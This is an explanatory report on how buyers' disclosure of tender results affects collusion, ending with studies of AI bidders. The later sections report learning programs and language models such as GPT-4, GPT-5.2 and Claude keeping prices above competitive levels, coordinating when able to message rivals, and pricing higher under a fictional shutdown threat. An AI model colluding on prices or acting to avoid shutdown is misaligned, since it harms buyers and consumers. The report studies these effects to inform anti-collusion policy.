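Withholding bids does much less to stop a ring that has agreed whose turn it is to win. Suppose suppliers A, B, C and D bid for one contract every quarter and win in that order. The firm whose turn it is bids the agreed price, the other three bid higher, and the winner makes a profit of 100. If a firm wins out of turn, all four go back to competing and make no profit. They can police this arrangement from the winner's name alone, without knowing any prices.

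A supplier is most tempted to cheat just after its own turn, when its next one is furthest away. Suppose A won last quarter and is thinking of undercutting B:

- If A cheats, it makes 100 now and nothing afterwards.
- If A waits, it makes 100 in three quarters' time and another 100 every four quarters after that. With a discount factor of 0.97, those profits are worth 796 today.

A will wait. The critical discount factor, at which δ³ + δ⁴ = 1, is about 0.82. This is slightly higher than the 0.75 for four sellers who share every quarter's sales, but far below 0.97.

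Minimal disclosure changes this less than one might expect. B expected to win, so when the buyer tells it that it lost, it knows that someone cheated. It doesn't know who, but it can start competing in the next tender anyway. Even if A also won that tender, which was meant for C, at the full price, B and C would both be competing by the quarter after that. A would have gained at most 197 and given up 796. Hiding everything but each firm's own result raises the critical discount factor to 0.89 at most, so four patient suppliers can still keep to their turns.

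Secrecy would hinder collusion more if outsiders sometimes won, because B could not then tell whether A had cheated or a new firm had offered a better price. If the ring broke up after every such loss, it wouldn't last long, and if it ignored these losses, its members could cheat and blame an outsider. Publishing the winner's name would show the ring whether a member had cheated. A buyer who attracts new bidders therefore gains more from withholding the name than one who always gets bids from the same four firms.

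Taking turns can reduce the ring's total profit, because the firm whose turn it is may not be the one that can do the job most cheaply. Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz explain in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* that earlier theory showed a cartel can take the whole gain from collusion if its members can pay one another. Promises of future profits work almost as well if the members are patient and talk before each auction. Aoyagi (2007) describes rotation as the simplest version of such a promise, since the current winner passes future profits to the others by going to the back of the queue.

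Suppliers who never talk find it harder to collude, and hiding winners' names may help prevent it. *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions* studies bidders who can see who won in the past but not what anyone bid. At first they cannot tell one another apart, and a bidder becomes identifiable only by winning. In this model, collusion is impossible if bidders can't use names at all, but once winners have names, sufficiently patient bidders can collude without talking.

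This seems to conflict with Bergemann and Hörner's remark that rotation is always possible, even under minimal disclosure. But rotation works under minimal disclosure if each firm already knows when its turn comes, as firms that have agreed on an order do. Hiding names can still make it harder for firms without such an agreement to fall into a pattern of taking turns.

Small groups may also coordinate without seeing losing bids. In India's online farm-produce market, e-NAM, traders can see recent prices and quantities but not the losing bids or who made them. In *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency*, Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026) study lots that attracted at most seven bids each and report signs of code bidding, in which traders use their bids to signal how they want to divide the market. They attribute the coordination partly to traders knowing how much produce is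 coming. The equivalent for a buyer would be publishing a timetable of future tenders. But the disclosure rule was the same throughout, so the study can't show what difference publishing or hiding the bids would make.

Explicit rings are probably the more common problem in public tenders. Aoyagi describes a set of Japanese bid-rigging cases in which, according to the competition authority, the firms had chosen the winner beforehand every time. Minimal disclosure would have hidden the other bids from those firms, but each chosen winner would still have known at once if another firm had taken its contract.

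## Choosing who is told, how late and in what detail

A buyer who decides against full disclosure can still reveal more than whether each bidder won. It can tell some people and not others, release prices late, or publish only averages. Sellers can sometimes work out the hidden prices from late or averaged figures, so the buyer has to check whether they could do so before relying on either method.

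### Telling only other buyers

American hospitals share prices among themselves through PriceGuide, a subscription service run by the non-profit ECRI Institute. Members send in all their purchase orders every month. Each hospital can see how much it would have saved by paying the average or lowest price other members paid for the same item. It can also look up individual orders, but not the names of the hospitals that placed them.

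In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, Grennan and Swanson (2019) studied orders from 2009 to 2014. New members supplied a year of older orders when they joined, so the economists could compare each hospital's prices before and after it first saw the data. Hospitals that joined at other times served as a control group. The economists looked most closely at drug-releasing stents, small tubes that hold a heart artery open, which 508 facilities bought at an average of $1,615 each.

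The average price fell by only $3, which could easily be chance. But where the price a hospital had been paying for a brand was in the top fifth, it fell by $27, and by $71 if the hospital also bought a lot of that brand. The savings grew as contracts came up for renegotiation. A year after hospitals joined, the reduction for the top fifth had reached about $96.

Hospitals might have paid less because they learned how low a price a supplier would accept, or because managers could now see which of their negotiators were doing badly. Grennan and Swanson separated these explanations by looking at newly launched stents. For the first few months the service had no prices for them, but negotiators at member hospitals knew their managers would be able to compare prices later. Most of the savings came only when the prices appeared, which suggests that hospitals were learning what suppliers would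 accept.

Across 52 types of product, the hospitals with the most to gain, those paying high prices for large quantities, saved 3.9 percent on items that doctors choose themselves, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6 percent on commodities such as gloves. The lowest prices seem to have risen in some categories, as they would if suppliers became reluctant to give discounts that other hospitals would see. The evidence for this rise is weak, because the estimate for the items doctors choose was a rise of 1.4 percent under one method and a fall of 0.7 percent under another.

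It is less clear how well such data stay hidden from sellers. A hospital that complains to a manufacturer that others pay less for the same stent reveals nothing, because the manufacturer sold to the others too. The risk arises when a hospital shows one manufacturer a competitor's price and asks for a match. The orders identify the supplier, so a manufacturer that obtained them would see its competitors' transaction prices in detail. Grennan and Swanson did not measure how often manufacturers saw competitors' prices. Their method would also miss much of the harm, since manufacturers who used leaked prices to collude would probably raise prices for members and non-members alike. They warn that a wider transparency policy could have different effects.

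Sharing prices among buyers can produce modest savings without a public newsletter. It suits goods that many buyers purchase from the same sellers, and it depends on buyers not telling sellers what their competitors charge.

### Which information is most dangerous

Kühn (2001), in *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms*, argues that authorities should fight collusion mainly by restricting the kinds of communication most likely to help it. Courts can rarely tell from market data whether prices are close to the monopoly level, but they can establish what firms told each other. Overgaard and Møllgaard paraphrase his rules as follows:

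| What sellers communicate | Kühn's rule |
|---|---|
| Future prices and production plans, in private | Ban it |
| Future prices and production plans, in public | Allow it unless a closer look shows harm, especially if it commits the seller to its customers |
| Each firm's past and present prices and quantities | Treat it as highly suspect, and let the firms try to prove that it is harmless |
| Each firm's past and present cost and demand data | Presume that it is harmless, and let the authority try to prove otherwise |
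| Aggregated data | Mostly allow it, but check that the aggregation really hides individual firms |

Kühn was writing about sellers informing one another, but an award notice can give them the same information. A named winner's price is an individual past price, and he treats exchanges of such prices as highly suspect. A notice is less suspect in one respect, because customers can read it too. *Communication and Market Sharing* reports that European case law is more likely to treat an exchange as harmful if customers and potential entrants can't see it.

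### Three European cases

The European Commission applied similar reasoning to farm tractors in 1992. Since 1975, eight manufacturers and importers in the United Kingdom had used Department of Transport records to see how many tractors each had sold. Four firms had 77 percent of the market, demand was falling and factories had spare capacity. In such a market, the Commission wrote, "Uncertainty and secrecy between suppliers is a vital element of competition". It objected to the exchange itself, because rivals would notice and respond sooner when a firm won extra sales. It didn't allege that the firms had colluded.

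The firms replied that they needed the figures to process warranty claims and monitor their sales staff. The Commission answered that each firm could do this by comparing its own sales with the industry total, which it was willing to let them have. Denmark approved its concrete scheme just a year later.

In two other cases the Commission specified how many firms a total must cover to conceal each firm's figures. According to Overgaard and Møllgaard, it required at least four firms in *Wastepaper* (1987) and at least three in *Cartonboard* (1996).

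### Recovering a rival's price from an average

An average price for only two sellers lets each work out what the other charged. Suppose two concrete plants sell equal amounts and an authority publishes their average price, 375 kroner. A plant that charged 400 kroner can double the average and subtract its own price to find that its rival charged 2 × 375 − 400 = 350 kroner.

Unequal sales make a rival's price only slightly harder to work out if the authority publishes the total volume as well as the average price. Suppose a plant sold 600 of the 1,000 cubic metres at 400 kroner each, and the average was 380. Total sales were 380,000 kroner, of which the plant took 240,000. Its rival therefore sold the other 400 cubic metres for 140,000 kroner, or 350 each.

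With three equal sellers and an average of 380, a seller that charged 400 knows that the other two prices add up to 740. If all three had agreed on 400, it knows someone has cheated, but not whether one rival charged 340 or both charged 370. If two of the three compare prices, however, they can work out the third. Requiring at least three sellers in an average therefore protects a firm only if its rivals don't share their prices with each other.

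The minimum should also count independent owners. An average over the Haarup, Østjysk and Unicon plants near Aarhus would have covered three plants but only two owners, and the owner of the first two could have worked out Unicon's price. A larger group hides individual price cuts better. When one of ten equal sellers cuts its price by 50 kroner, the average falls by only 5 kroner, and rounding to the nearest 10 may hide the change entirely.

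Publishing a running average can also reveal the price of a single contract. If a buyer reports an average of 380 after three contracts of equal size and 375 after four, sellers can work out that the fourth was priced at 4 × 375 − 3 × 380 = 360. The buyer would do better to publish one average a year, covering a new set of contracts each time.

Publishing an industry total can help sellers collude even if nobody can work out individual figures from it. A seller that has lost orders can check the industry's total sales to see whether the whole market has shrunk. *Information exchange in cartels* uses Stigler's model of secret price cuts to identify circumstances in which collusion is difficult without any exchange of information but nearly perfect once the firms' total sales are public. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that aggregation makes data safe to publish.

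### How long to wait

Delaying the release of prices helps only if the delay is long enough to make undercutting more profitable for sellers than colluding. The three-month delay in Denmark didn't stop prices around Aarhus from rising. In the earlier calculation, four sellers with a discount factor of 0.97 a quarter could sustain collusion even if they discovered a price cut eight quarters late. If they bid only once a year, under the same assumptions, they could sustain it with one extra year of delay but not two. A buyer with an annual contract would therefore have to withhold the price until it had made at least two more awards.

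These figures are rough and are based on the assumption that rivals learn nothing in the meantime. A ring whose members take turns winning needs only the winner's name to check that its members are complying, so publishing the name immediately and the price three years later would hardly hinder it.

Delay also harms people with good reasons to want the information. Other buyers get prices too old to bargain with, and a losing bidder who suspects unfair treatment may have only days to object before the contract is signed. A single release date for everyone is therefore a poor design.

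### Britain hides its cement figures

British authorities later did nearly the opposite of the Danes by restricting what cement producers could learn about one another. The Office of Fair Trading called for an investigation in January 2012, and two years later the Competition Commission concluded that cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating and that this probably raised prices. The Commission decided to impose the restrictions and to make one producer, Lafarge Tarmac, sell a cement plant to let in a new competitor. Two producers challenged parts of its report, which delayed the restrictions until 2016, when the Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), put them into two orders.

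The CMA's *Cement Market Data Order 2016* (2016) covers the quantities that firms produce and sell. Its main rules are:

- A producer may not publish its own figures, or a total covering fewer than three producers, until five years after the period they describe.
- A trade association may not receive any one producer's figures during those five years. An independent third party may collect them and give the association totals covering at least three producers.
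- The third party has to hold back even these totals for at least three months.
- Government bodies and the Office for National Statistics can still collect each producer's figures directly.

The three-month wait for totals makes sense if sellers can use them to tell a slump from a rival's price cut. The exemption for official statistics lets the government keep the data even when competitors lose access to it.

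The CMA's *Price Announcement Order 2016* (2016) bans generic letters in which a supplier tells all its customers about a future price change. A supplier can still write to a customer about that customer's price, but the letter must give the customer's name and address, the present or last price, any new price proposed and the date of the change. A letter that announces an intention to raise prices without giving details specific to the customer counts as generic. The order makes exceptions for introductory offers and minor charges such as weekend delivery.

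A generic letter resembles the airlines' advance fare announcements, because rivals can easily get a copy and the sender may still negotiate different terms with each customer. A letter that names one customer and its actual price reveals much less about what the supplier will charge other customers.

Cement volumes have leaked in less obvious ways. In 2020 Hanson, another producer, accidentally sent its trade association's accounts team a subscription payment, the payment advice and an invoice. The CMA treated all three as breaches because they could be used to work out cement volumes, according to Scottish Construction Now's *CMA writes to Hanson UK on breaches of the Cement Market Data Order*. The CMA's *Public letter to Tarmac 2022* (2022) describes how Tarmac sent the association six years of production figures for one plant in a hidden spreadsheet tab.

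Both orders still appear to be in force. They last until the CMA varies or revokes them, and its page for the price-letter order records no change since 2016. In 2026 the CMA's *Provisional decision* on older market remedies proposed removing separate promises that the World Business Council for Sustainable Development had made about cement data, but this would not end either order.

Nobody seems to have shown how much the restrictions lowered prices. Isolating their effect would be hard because the authorities also brought in a new competitor. The orders are better evidence of how a careful regulator hides information than of how much buyers gain as a result.

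### What openness is good for

Secrecy can also make corruption and bid rigging harder to detect, because the people who could catch them often need the information being withheld. An official who favours a friend's firm can write a vague tender, score the bids in the firm's favour and withhold the results. If a losing bidder sees its own scores, the reasons for them and what the winner offered, it can tell whether the decision makes sense and challenge it if not. It has a strong motive to look and usually knows the work better than an auditor does.

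Outsiders can also look for collusion across many tenders. Suppose four firms have each won once. If each is equally likely to win any later tender, the chance that the next eight tenders repeat that order twice is 1 in 65,536. A journalist could spot that pattern from the winners' names alone. With the losing bids, the journalist could also check, for example, whether the losers always bid the same few percent above the winner. Such patterns justify an investigation but don't prove collusion, because they sometimes have innocent causes, such as a firm being too busy with its last contract to want the next one.

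Delaying the release of bids hinders collusion more than it hinders detection. Three-year-old bids can still lead to fines or a claim for damages, but a ring that learns about cheating three years late will have trouble deterring it. This is a reason to release losing bids late rather than keep them secret permanently, although the colluding firms may win several more contracts before anyone sees the pattern.

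Publication also attracts new suppliers, as Duguay, Rauter and Samuels found in the comparison of European contracts mentioned earlier (*The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*, 2023). The European Union had already been publishing these contract notices, but they were difficult to analyse until it made the data available for bulk download. Buyers then became more likely to use competitive procedures and to choose the lowest bid. But suppliers delivered late and renegotiated prices more often, so the lower prices at award overstate what taxpayers gained.

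This is the best evidence against routine secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing losing bids would lower prices. The download covered calls for tenders as well as awards, and the study compares their combined effect with contracts that stayed outside the scheme. Before the change, existing suppliers could already look up past awards in their own market with some effort, so newcomers probably learned more from the new format than existing suppliers did. A buyer who publishes awards for the first time might help established suppliers much more than the new format did.

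### What the law lets a buyer hide

The law often limits public buyers' choice about what to disclose. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive (2014/24/EU) requires an award notice for contracts above certain values, and losing bidders can ask for the winner's name and the relative advantages of its bid. But buyers can withhold particular details from the public or from losing bidders if releasing them "might prejudice fair competition between economic operators". This exception lets a buyer withhold unit prices that would help suppliers collude, but it doesn't justify routinely withholding whole awards.

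The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has applied to most new public purchasing outside Scotland since February 2025. Buyers must publish award notices and give each bidder whose tender they assessed a summary explaining the result. For most contracts above £5 million, they must also publish the contract itself. They can withhold sensitive commercial information when an overriding public interest justifies it. The definition of such information covers harm to the commercial interests of "any person", which arguably includes the buyer, who will pay more if its suppliers collude.

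American federal law gives agencies less choice about what to disclose. When agencies use sealed bidding, they must open the bids publicly. When they negotiate, a losing bidder can ask for a debriefing that includes the winner's overall evaluated cost and technical rating. The government also posts award amounts and recipients on a public website. It began rewriting its purchasing regulation in 2025, so agencies need to check which text applies to a particular purchase.

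The OECD recommends more secrecy than these laws do. In its 2009 guidelines on bid rigging, it told buyers to avoid publishing competitively sensitive information about tender results, and in its 2025 checklist it still advises them not to let bidders learn one another's identities. A public buyer can follow this advice only where the law allows, and freedom-of-information requests may further limit what it can keep secret. A private buyer can usually decide for itself what to disclose, but it should state this in the tender documents so that bidders know before they price the work.

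### Keeping everything and releasing it in stages

A buyer can meet most of the demands for accountability by keeping a complete record and giving different people different parts of it:

1. Save every bid with the bidder's name, the time it arrived, its scores and the reasons for them. Store this where the officials who ran the tender can't alter it, and give auditors and the competition authority access from the start.
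2. List what the law requires the buyer to publish. For anything else, record why it is being held back and fix a release date, so that an official can't bury an embarrassing award by postponing it again and again.
3. Give each losing bidder its own scores promptly, with the reasons it lost. Describe the winner's advantages in words where the law allows, and leave out its unit prices.
4. Publish the winner and the total value if required, but not the losing bids or a breakdown of the price.
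5. Release the detailed prices after at least two more awards for the same work. If other buyers need something sooner, publish a rounded yearly average covering as many independent owners as possible.
6. Before each release, ask a colleague to play the part of a bidder. Give them that bidder's own figures and everything already public, and see whether they can work out a rival's price.

The colleague should search the files as well as the figures, including hidden spreadsheet tabs, invoices and any fee that depends on sales. Auditors should check the full record for suspicious patterns at least once a year, because outsiders cannot do so until the losing bids are released.

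## How AI bidders respond to what they are told

The advice to withhold losing bids rests on theory about sellers who reason about one another, and on experiments with people. Some bids now come from AI bidders, which are programs that choose prices or bids themselves. Advertisers, for example, use them in thousands of online auctions a day for the chance to show an advertisement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated auctions of this kind and found that the programs competed much harder when the auctioneer revealed more about rivals' bids.

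### Two programs that learn by trial and error

The bidders in these simulations are buyers, but reversing and rescaling the paper's figures turns the auction into a tender. Suppose two programs repeatedly bid against each other for the same job. The job costs each of them 300 kroner, and they can bid anything from 305 to 395 in steps of 5. The lower bid wins, the buyer pays that price, and a random draw settles ties. In a single tender, two rational suppliers would both bid 305.

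The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each keeps a table of the 19 possible bids, with an estimate of what each bid will earn now and in the future. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random. After each tender it revises the estimate for the bid it has just made:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (profit from this tender + 0.99 × highest estimate in the table)

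A program's only feedback is whether it won. It has no data on its rival's bid or on who won last time, so it can't detect a price cut, let alone punish one. Across 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the average price was the equivalent of 376 kroner, even though the usual theory of collusion would predict competition when bidders can't punish price cuts.

Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the high prices by a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

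1. Both programs bid 370. Each wins half the tenders and makes an average of 35 kroner per tender.
2. One program happens to try 365, wins every time and makes 65. It switches to 365.
3. The other now earns nothing at 370. Its estimate for 370 falls until other bids look better, and after some experimenting it also arrives at 365.
4. Each program again wins half the tenders, but now makes only 32.50. The first program's estimate for 370 still dates mostly from when both were bidding 370, because it revises an estimate only when it makes that bid.
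5. Bidding 370 therefore looks better than 365, and the program goes back to it. With some luck the other does the same, and both make 35 again.

Prices don't fall far in step 2 because the winner is paid its own bid and so learns to undercut by as little as possible. Many economists call the result algorithmic collusion, although the programs, unlike tacitly colluding sellers, don't take possible retaliation into account.

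If the buyer tells each program after each tender the price it had to beat, the program can work out what each of the 19 bids would have earned, and it revises its estimates for all of them. This changes step 4. While the rival is bidding 365, a bid of 370 would have earned nothing, so the estimate for 370 falls sharply. A bid of 360 would have won every time and made 60. The program therefore lowers its bid, and prices fall to about 310.

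The extra information weakens collusion by making the programs short-sighted. The revised estimate for a bid of 370 shows what it would have earned against the rival's last bid, but leaves out what the two programs could earn if both returned to 370.

Google began giving advertisers this feedback in 2019, when it changed its display auctions so that winners pay what they bid. This shows that the remedy is practical, but it isn't evidence that the feedback raised Google's revenue.

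### Learning from a bid and policing it

In a tender with only two bidders, this feedback amounts to full disclosure, because the loser learns the winning price and the winner learns the losing one. With four bidders it reveals less, since the losers don't see one another's bids. The winner still learns how much more it could have charged, which seems to make people bid less competitively.

The results for people and programs can both be right, because a bidder can use a rival's bid to work out what it should have bid, or to check whether the rival has kept to a high price. The programs in the simulation could do only the first. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that stored recent bids might use the same feedback to take turns winning, and that disclosure could then backfire.

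They found that paying the winner the second-lowest bid also worked as a remedy on their programs. The programs then competed down to 305 with no feedback, since a winner no longer gains by bidding just below its rival. But this rule would help a ring that deliberately takes turns. The firm whose turn it is can bid 305 and still collect the other firm's 395, while a firm that cheated could at best match the 305 and make almost nothing. With 19 possible bids, the critical discount factor for taking turns is about 0.03 under this rule by the paper's formulas, compared with 0.63 when the winner is paid its own bid.

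The problem that feedback solves may also be less common than the simulation suggests. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the uncompetitive bids, but the result did not hold up when they changed the settings of the Q-learning programs, and it disappeared when those programs faced other popular kinds of learning program. They conclude that algorithmic collusion is the exception in these auctions.

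Bichler and colleagues give a different reason why auctions in which winners pay their own bids might bring in less money. The agencies that bid for advertisers usually have a fixed budget and try to maximise the return on each euro rather than profit. When few such bidders compete, they pay less on average if winners pay their own bids than if winners pay the second-highest bid, even without collusion. Disappointing prices from AI bidders are therefore weak evidence of collusion unless one knows what the software is designed to maximise.

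Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, simulated a simplified public tender in which learning programs choose between a fair price and a collusive one. They found that the lowest-price rule generally resisted tacit coordination, though not always. Their model assumes that past bids are public, so the result is mildly reassuring about openness, but they didn't measure the effect of hiding the bids.

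All these programs learn slowly. At one tender a quarter, a million tenders would take 250,000 years. Some of the programs in Bichler and colleagues' study needed only a few thousand rounds, but even that would take centuries. The results matter for advertising exchanges and other markets that run automatic auctions all day. A supplier that bids once a year would first have to train its program on something other than its own tenders.

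### Language models that set prices

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary language, don't have this limitation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had them set prices for two competing firms. The study first appeared in January 2024 and was last revised in August 2026.

Each run lasts 300 periods. Before setting a price, a model receives its costs, its own sales and profits, both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods, and notes it has written to itself. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit. They don't mention collusion, and the models can't message each other.

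The original runs, from late 2023 and early 2024, used GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. When the instructions merely repeated that profit was the goal, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions pointed out that a firm usually sells more by undercutting its rival.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, using only the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price in the last 50 periods was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92, which one owner of both firms would have charged. Profits were 27.2, only about 40 percent of the way from the competitive level of 22.3 to the monopoly level of 33.8. The tendency is therefore not limited to the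 older model, and in follow-up work the team also found it, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

The GPT-4 runs suggest that the models used each other's past prices as colluding sellers would, but only to a limited extent. Under the instructions that produced higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. Under the other instructions, the response was only about 0.2 cents, and the evidence for it was weak.

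Fish and colleagues got better evidence by editing the models' notes. They went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then raised its price above the original by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Writing about avoiding a price war therefore seems to be part of what keeps the models' prices up.

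The experiments don't test whether hiding each firm's prices from the other would remove this fear, because both models could see both prices in every run. A model trained on a lot of text about price wars might avoid cutting its price even if its rival couldn't see the cut.

Another result suggests caution in applying standard theory to language models. In runs from spring 2025, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should find it harder to collude, but the average price was 1.69 with or without this instruction. With it, the models' plans also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Perhaps mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it more.

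### Language models that already know the price to beat

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in an auction closely modelled on the Q-learning one. Two models with the same value for an item bid against each other for 300 periods. After each period, both received the same feedback that had restored competition between the Q-learning programs: whether they had won and the lowest bid that would have won.

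The 24 runs, from March 2024, used two sets of instructions that differed in one clause. One set reminded the model that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when it wins, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true, and neither suggests colluding.

Each bidder made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value with the reminder about payments and 0.6 percent, which is almost fully competitive, with the reminder about winning. On the scale of the tender above, the buyer would pay about 323 kroner in the first case and 301 in the second.

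Feedback about the price to beat therefore didn't guarantee competition between these models. A few words in a supplier's private instructions, which the buyer will probably never see, made a large difference. Since every bidder received the feedback, the experiment can't show whether the feedback helped, hurt or had no effect. The finding is also more than two years old and comes from one old model, so it suggests only that the Q-learning result may not carry over.

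### When sellers can talk

Bidders' names matter partly because a firm that knows its rivals can contact them. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do when they can communicate. In each session, five buyers who valued a lot of metal at $100 traded for 30 rounds with five sellers who valued it at $80, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

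Sellers who could send messages tried to coordinate much more often, and their asking prices became more alike. The effect on what buyers paid is less clear. In the sessions with GPT-4.1, trades averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but each average comes from only ten sessions and the margins of error overlap. Sellers who could send messages also made less total profit, perhaps because they held out for prices that buyers refused.

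Pressure from the seller's own side had a larger effect. When Agrawal and colleagues added a message from a fictional chief executive threatening to shut a model down if its margins were too thin, the average price rose to $96.26. Warning the sellers that a regulator was reading their messages lowered the price to $86.24, but when they also received the threat, the price was $96.16, nearly the same as with the threat alone.

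The type of model made less difference. Groups of GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 and groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63, with mixed groups in between. Both models date from early 2025.

This experiment varied whether sellers could talk, but not the price information they received. It gives some support to keeping the list of bidders private, since a model can't write to a rival it doesn't know about. But it doesn't show what a model would do if it knew a rival's name and had no way to contact it.

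### News about demand

A buyer that announces how much it plans to order gives sellers information about demand. Wang and Ye simulated how this affects pairs of Q-learning sellers under full, partial and no disclosure. Unlike the programs in the auction simulation, these sellers remember both sellers' last prices, so they can respond to a price cut. Partial disclosure means reporting some slumps as booms, as in the earlier example of upper censorship.

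The results depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profit:

- Patient programs earned more when they knew nothing about demand than when they knew everything.
- Impatient programs earned more with full information.
- The best version of partial disclosure beat full disclosure at every level of patience, as the theory of upper censorship predicts. Some other versions did no better than full disclosure.

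The first two results are the opposite of what theory predicts, which is that impatient sellers are the ones who do better without the information. Both results held whether the sellers' products were identical or different. Wang and Ye conclude that stopping firms from sharing data could strengthen algorithmic collusion.

Announcing order volumes might therefore lower the prices that patient programs charge. A buyer would find this hard to act on, because the programmer sets a program's patience and the buyer can't observe it. The simulation also did not test the effect of publishing prices, since the sellers could always see them.

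### Rivals who buy the same software

Evidence from a real market comes from Australia, where large batteries buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Their owners compete, but most leave the bidding to software from outside firms, because bids can change every five minutes. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) matched batteries to their bidding software and found that Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider was known.

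In July 2025 a reform made public the total energy held by the batteries in each region during the last five minutes, and each battery's own level from the previous trading day. All bidders could then see much more clearly when stored power was scarce.

Bids from batteries that shared a provider already tended to move together in level and timing, and this tendency grew stronger after the reform. That isn't collusion in itself, because two batteries that run the same program and get the same news will tend to respond alike. The disclosure also had a clear benefit. Batteries raised their bids more when power was scarce and lowered them more when it was plentiful, which helps move energy to the hours when people need it most. These findings come from comparing bids before and after a single date, while the number of batteries was growing quickly, so other changes may have contributed.

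To find out whether the software was also softening competition, Eschenbaum looked at energy that batteries had priced too high to sell during the evening peak. The test goes like this:

1. Estimate what the stored energy would have been worth if the battery had kept it for later.
2. Lower the battery's bid just enough to sell more, and recalculate the market price.
3. Work out how the change would have affected the profit of the battery's owner, and of other owners using the same software.

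Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling more would have earned the owner an extra $200 but cost other owners on the same software $300. An independent owner would take the $200. The batteries in the study operated as if their owners would bear nearly all of the $300 loss. This pattern appeared only where one provider ran more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity priced near the market price, and it could not be tested above about 70 percent because there were too few separate owners.

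As a check, Eschenbaum replaced the batteries that shared software with 500 comparable groups of batteries that didn't. None explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers was 5.5 million dollars a year, assuming all other bids stayed the same.

This is strong evidence that shared software can soften competition, but weaker evidence about disclosure. The study links the reform to bids moving together, and a program could take other customers' profits into account whether or not the market publishes anything. Keeping bids secret may not help much, because a provider that prepares several rivals' bids already has them, even if the buyer tells each bidder only whether it won.

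### Which advice carries over

The table sorts these findings by what the bidders knew.

| Information | Type of bidder | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Q-learning programs without memory | High prices between similar programs, but not when different kinds of program competed | Simulation |
| Price needed to win | Q-learning programs without memory | Competition returned | Simulation |
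| Price needed to win | GPT-4 | Bids were competitive or not depending on the instructions; the feedback's own effect is unknown | Simulated auction |
| Rivals' past prices | GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | Prices stayed above competitive; the effect of hiding them is unknown | Simulated market |
| Rivals' identities, with a way to contact them | GPT-4.1 | More attempts to coordinate, with an unclear effect on prices paid | Simulated market |
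| Demand | Q-learning programs with memory | Full disclosure lowered profits for patient programs and raised them for impatient ones | Simulation |
| Stored energy, a sign of scarcity | Commercial battery software | Bids from the same provider moved together more | Market data |

Only the last row comes from a real market, and it concerns scarcity. All the evidence for telling bidders the price they had to beat comes from simulated programs with no memory of their rivals. A language model that sees 100 periods of history is much more like a human supplier in this respect, because it can use a rival's price either to improve its own bid or to enforce an agreement.

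A buyer who runs only occasional tenders, then, has little reason to start publishing losing bids just because some suppliers use AI to set their prices. A marketplace that runs thousands of automatic auctions a day has a better reason to try private feedback, especially if its bidders use simple learning programs. It can check the effect within weeks, and should watch for bidders starting to take turns winning.

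## Writing and testing a disclosure rule for awards to AI providers

A principal can buy AI in two ways, and each needs its own disclosure rule. In a service contract, the principal pays an AI provider such as OpenAI or Google to use its systems, and people at the provider set the price. In a task auction, the principal offers a job, such as translating this month's letters, and AI bidders compete for it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to search, negotiate and make deals on people's behalf in this way. A principal might sign a service contract every year or two but run a task auction every month or even every minute.

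### Prices and published deals in 2026

AI providers mostly charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and publish list prices per million tokens. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of AI models, shows these prices side by side. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter also shows how many tokens its customers use on each model. Rivals can therefore see quantities, which the Danish newsletter left out.

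Large customers often negotiate private discounts, but the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for federal agencies under a programme called OneGov, publishes its main ones. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The earlier contract price was $191 per user a year, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users, a GSA spokesperson said, as reported in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic agreed to a $1 price within days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026).

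The table compares the offers on GSA's *OneGov IT* page in the summer of 2026 with those on GSA's *Buy SI* page in late November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which GSA now often writes instead of AI.)

| Provider | Summer 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
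| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

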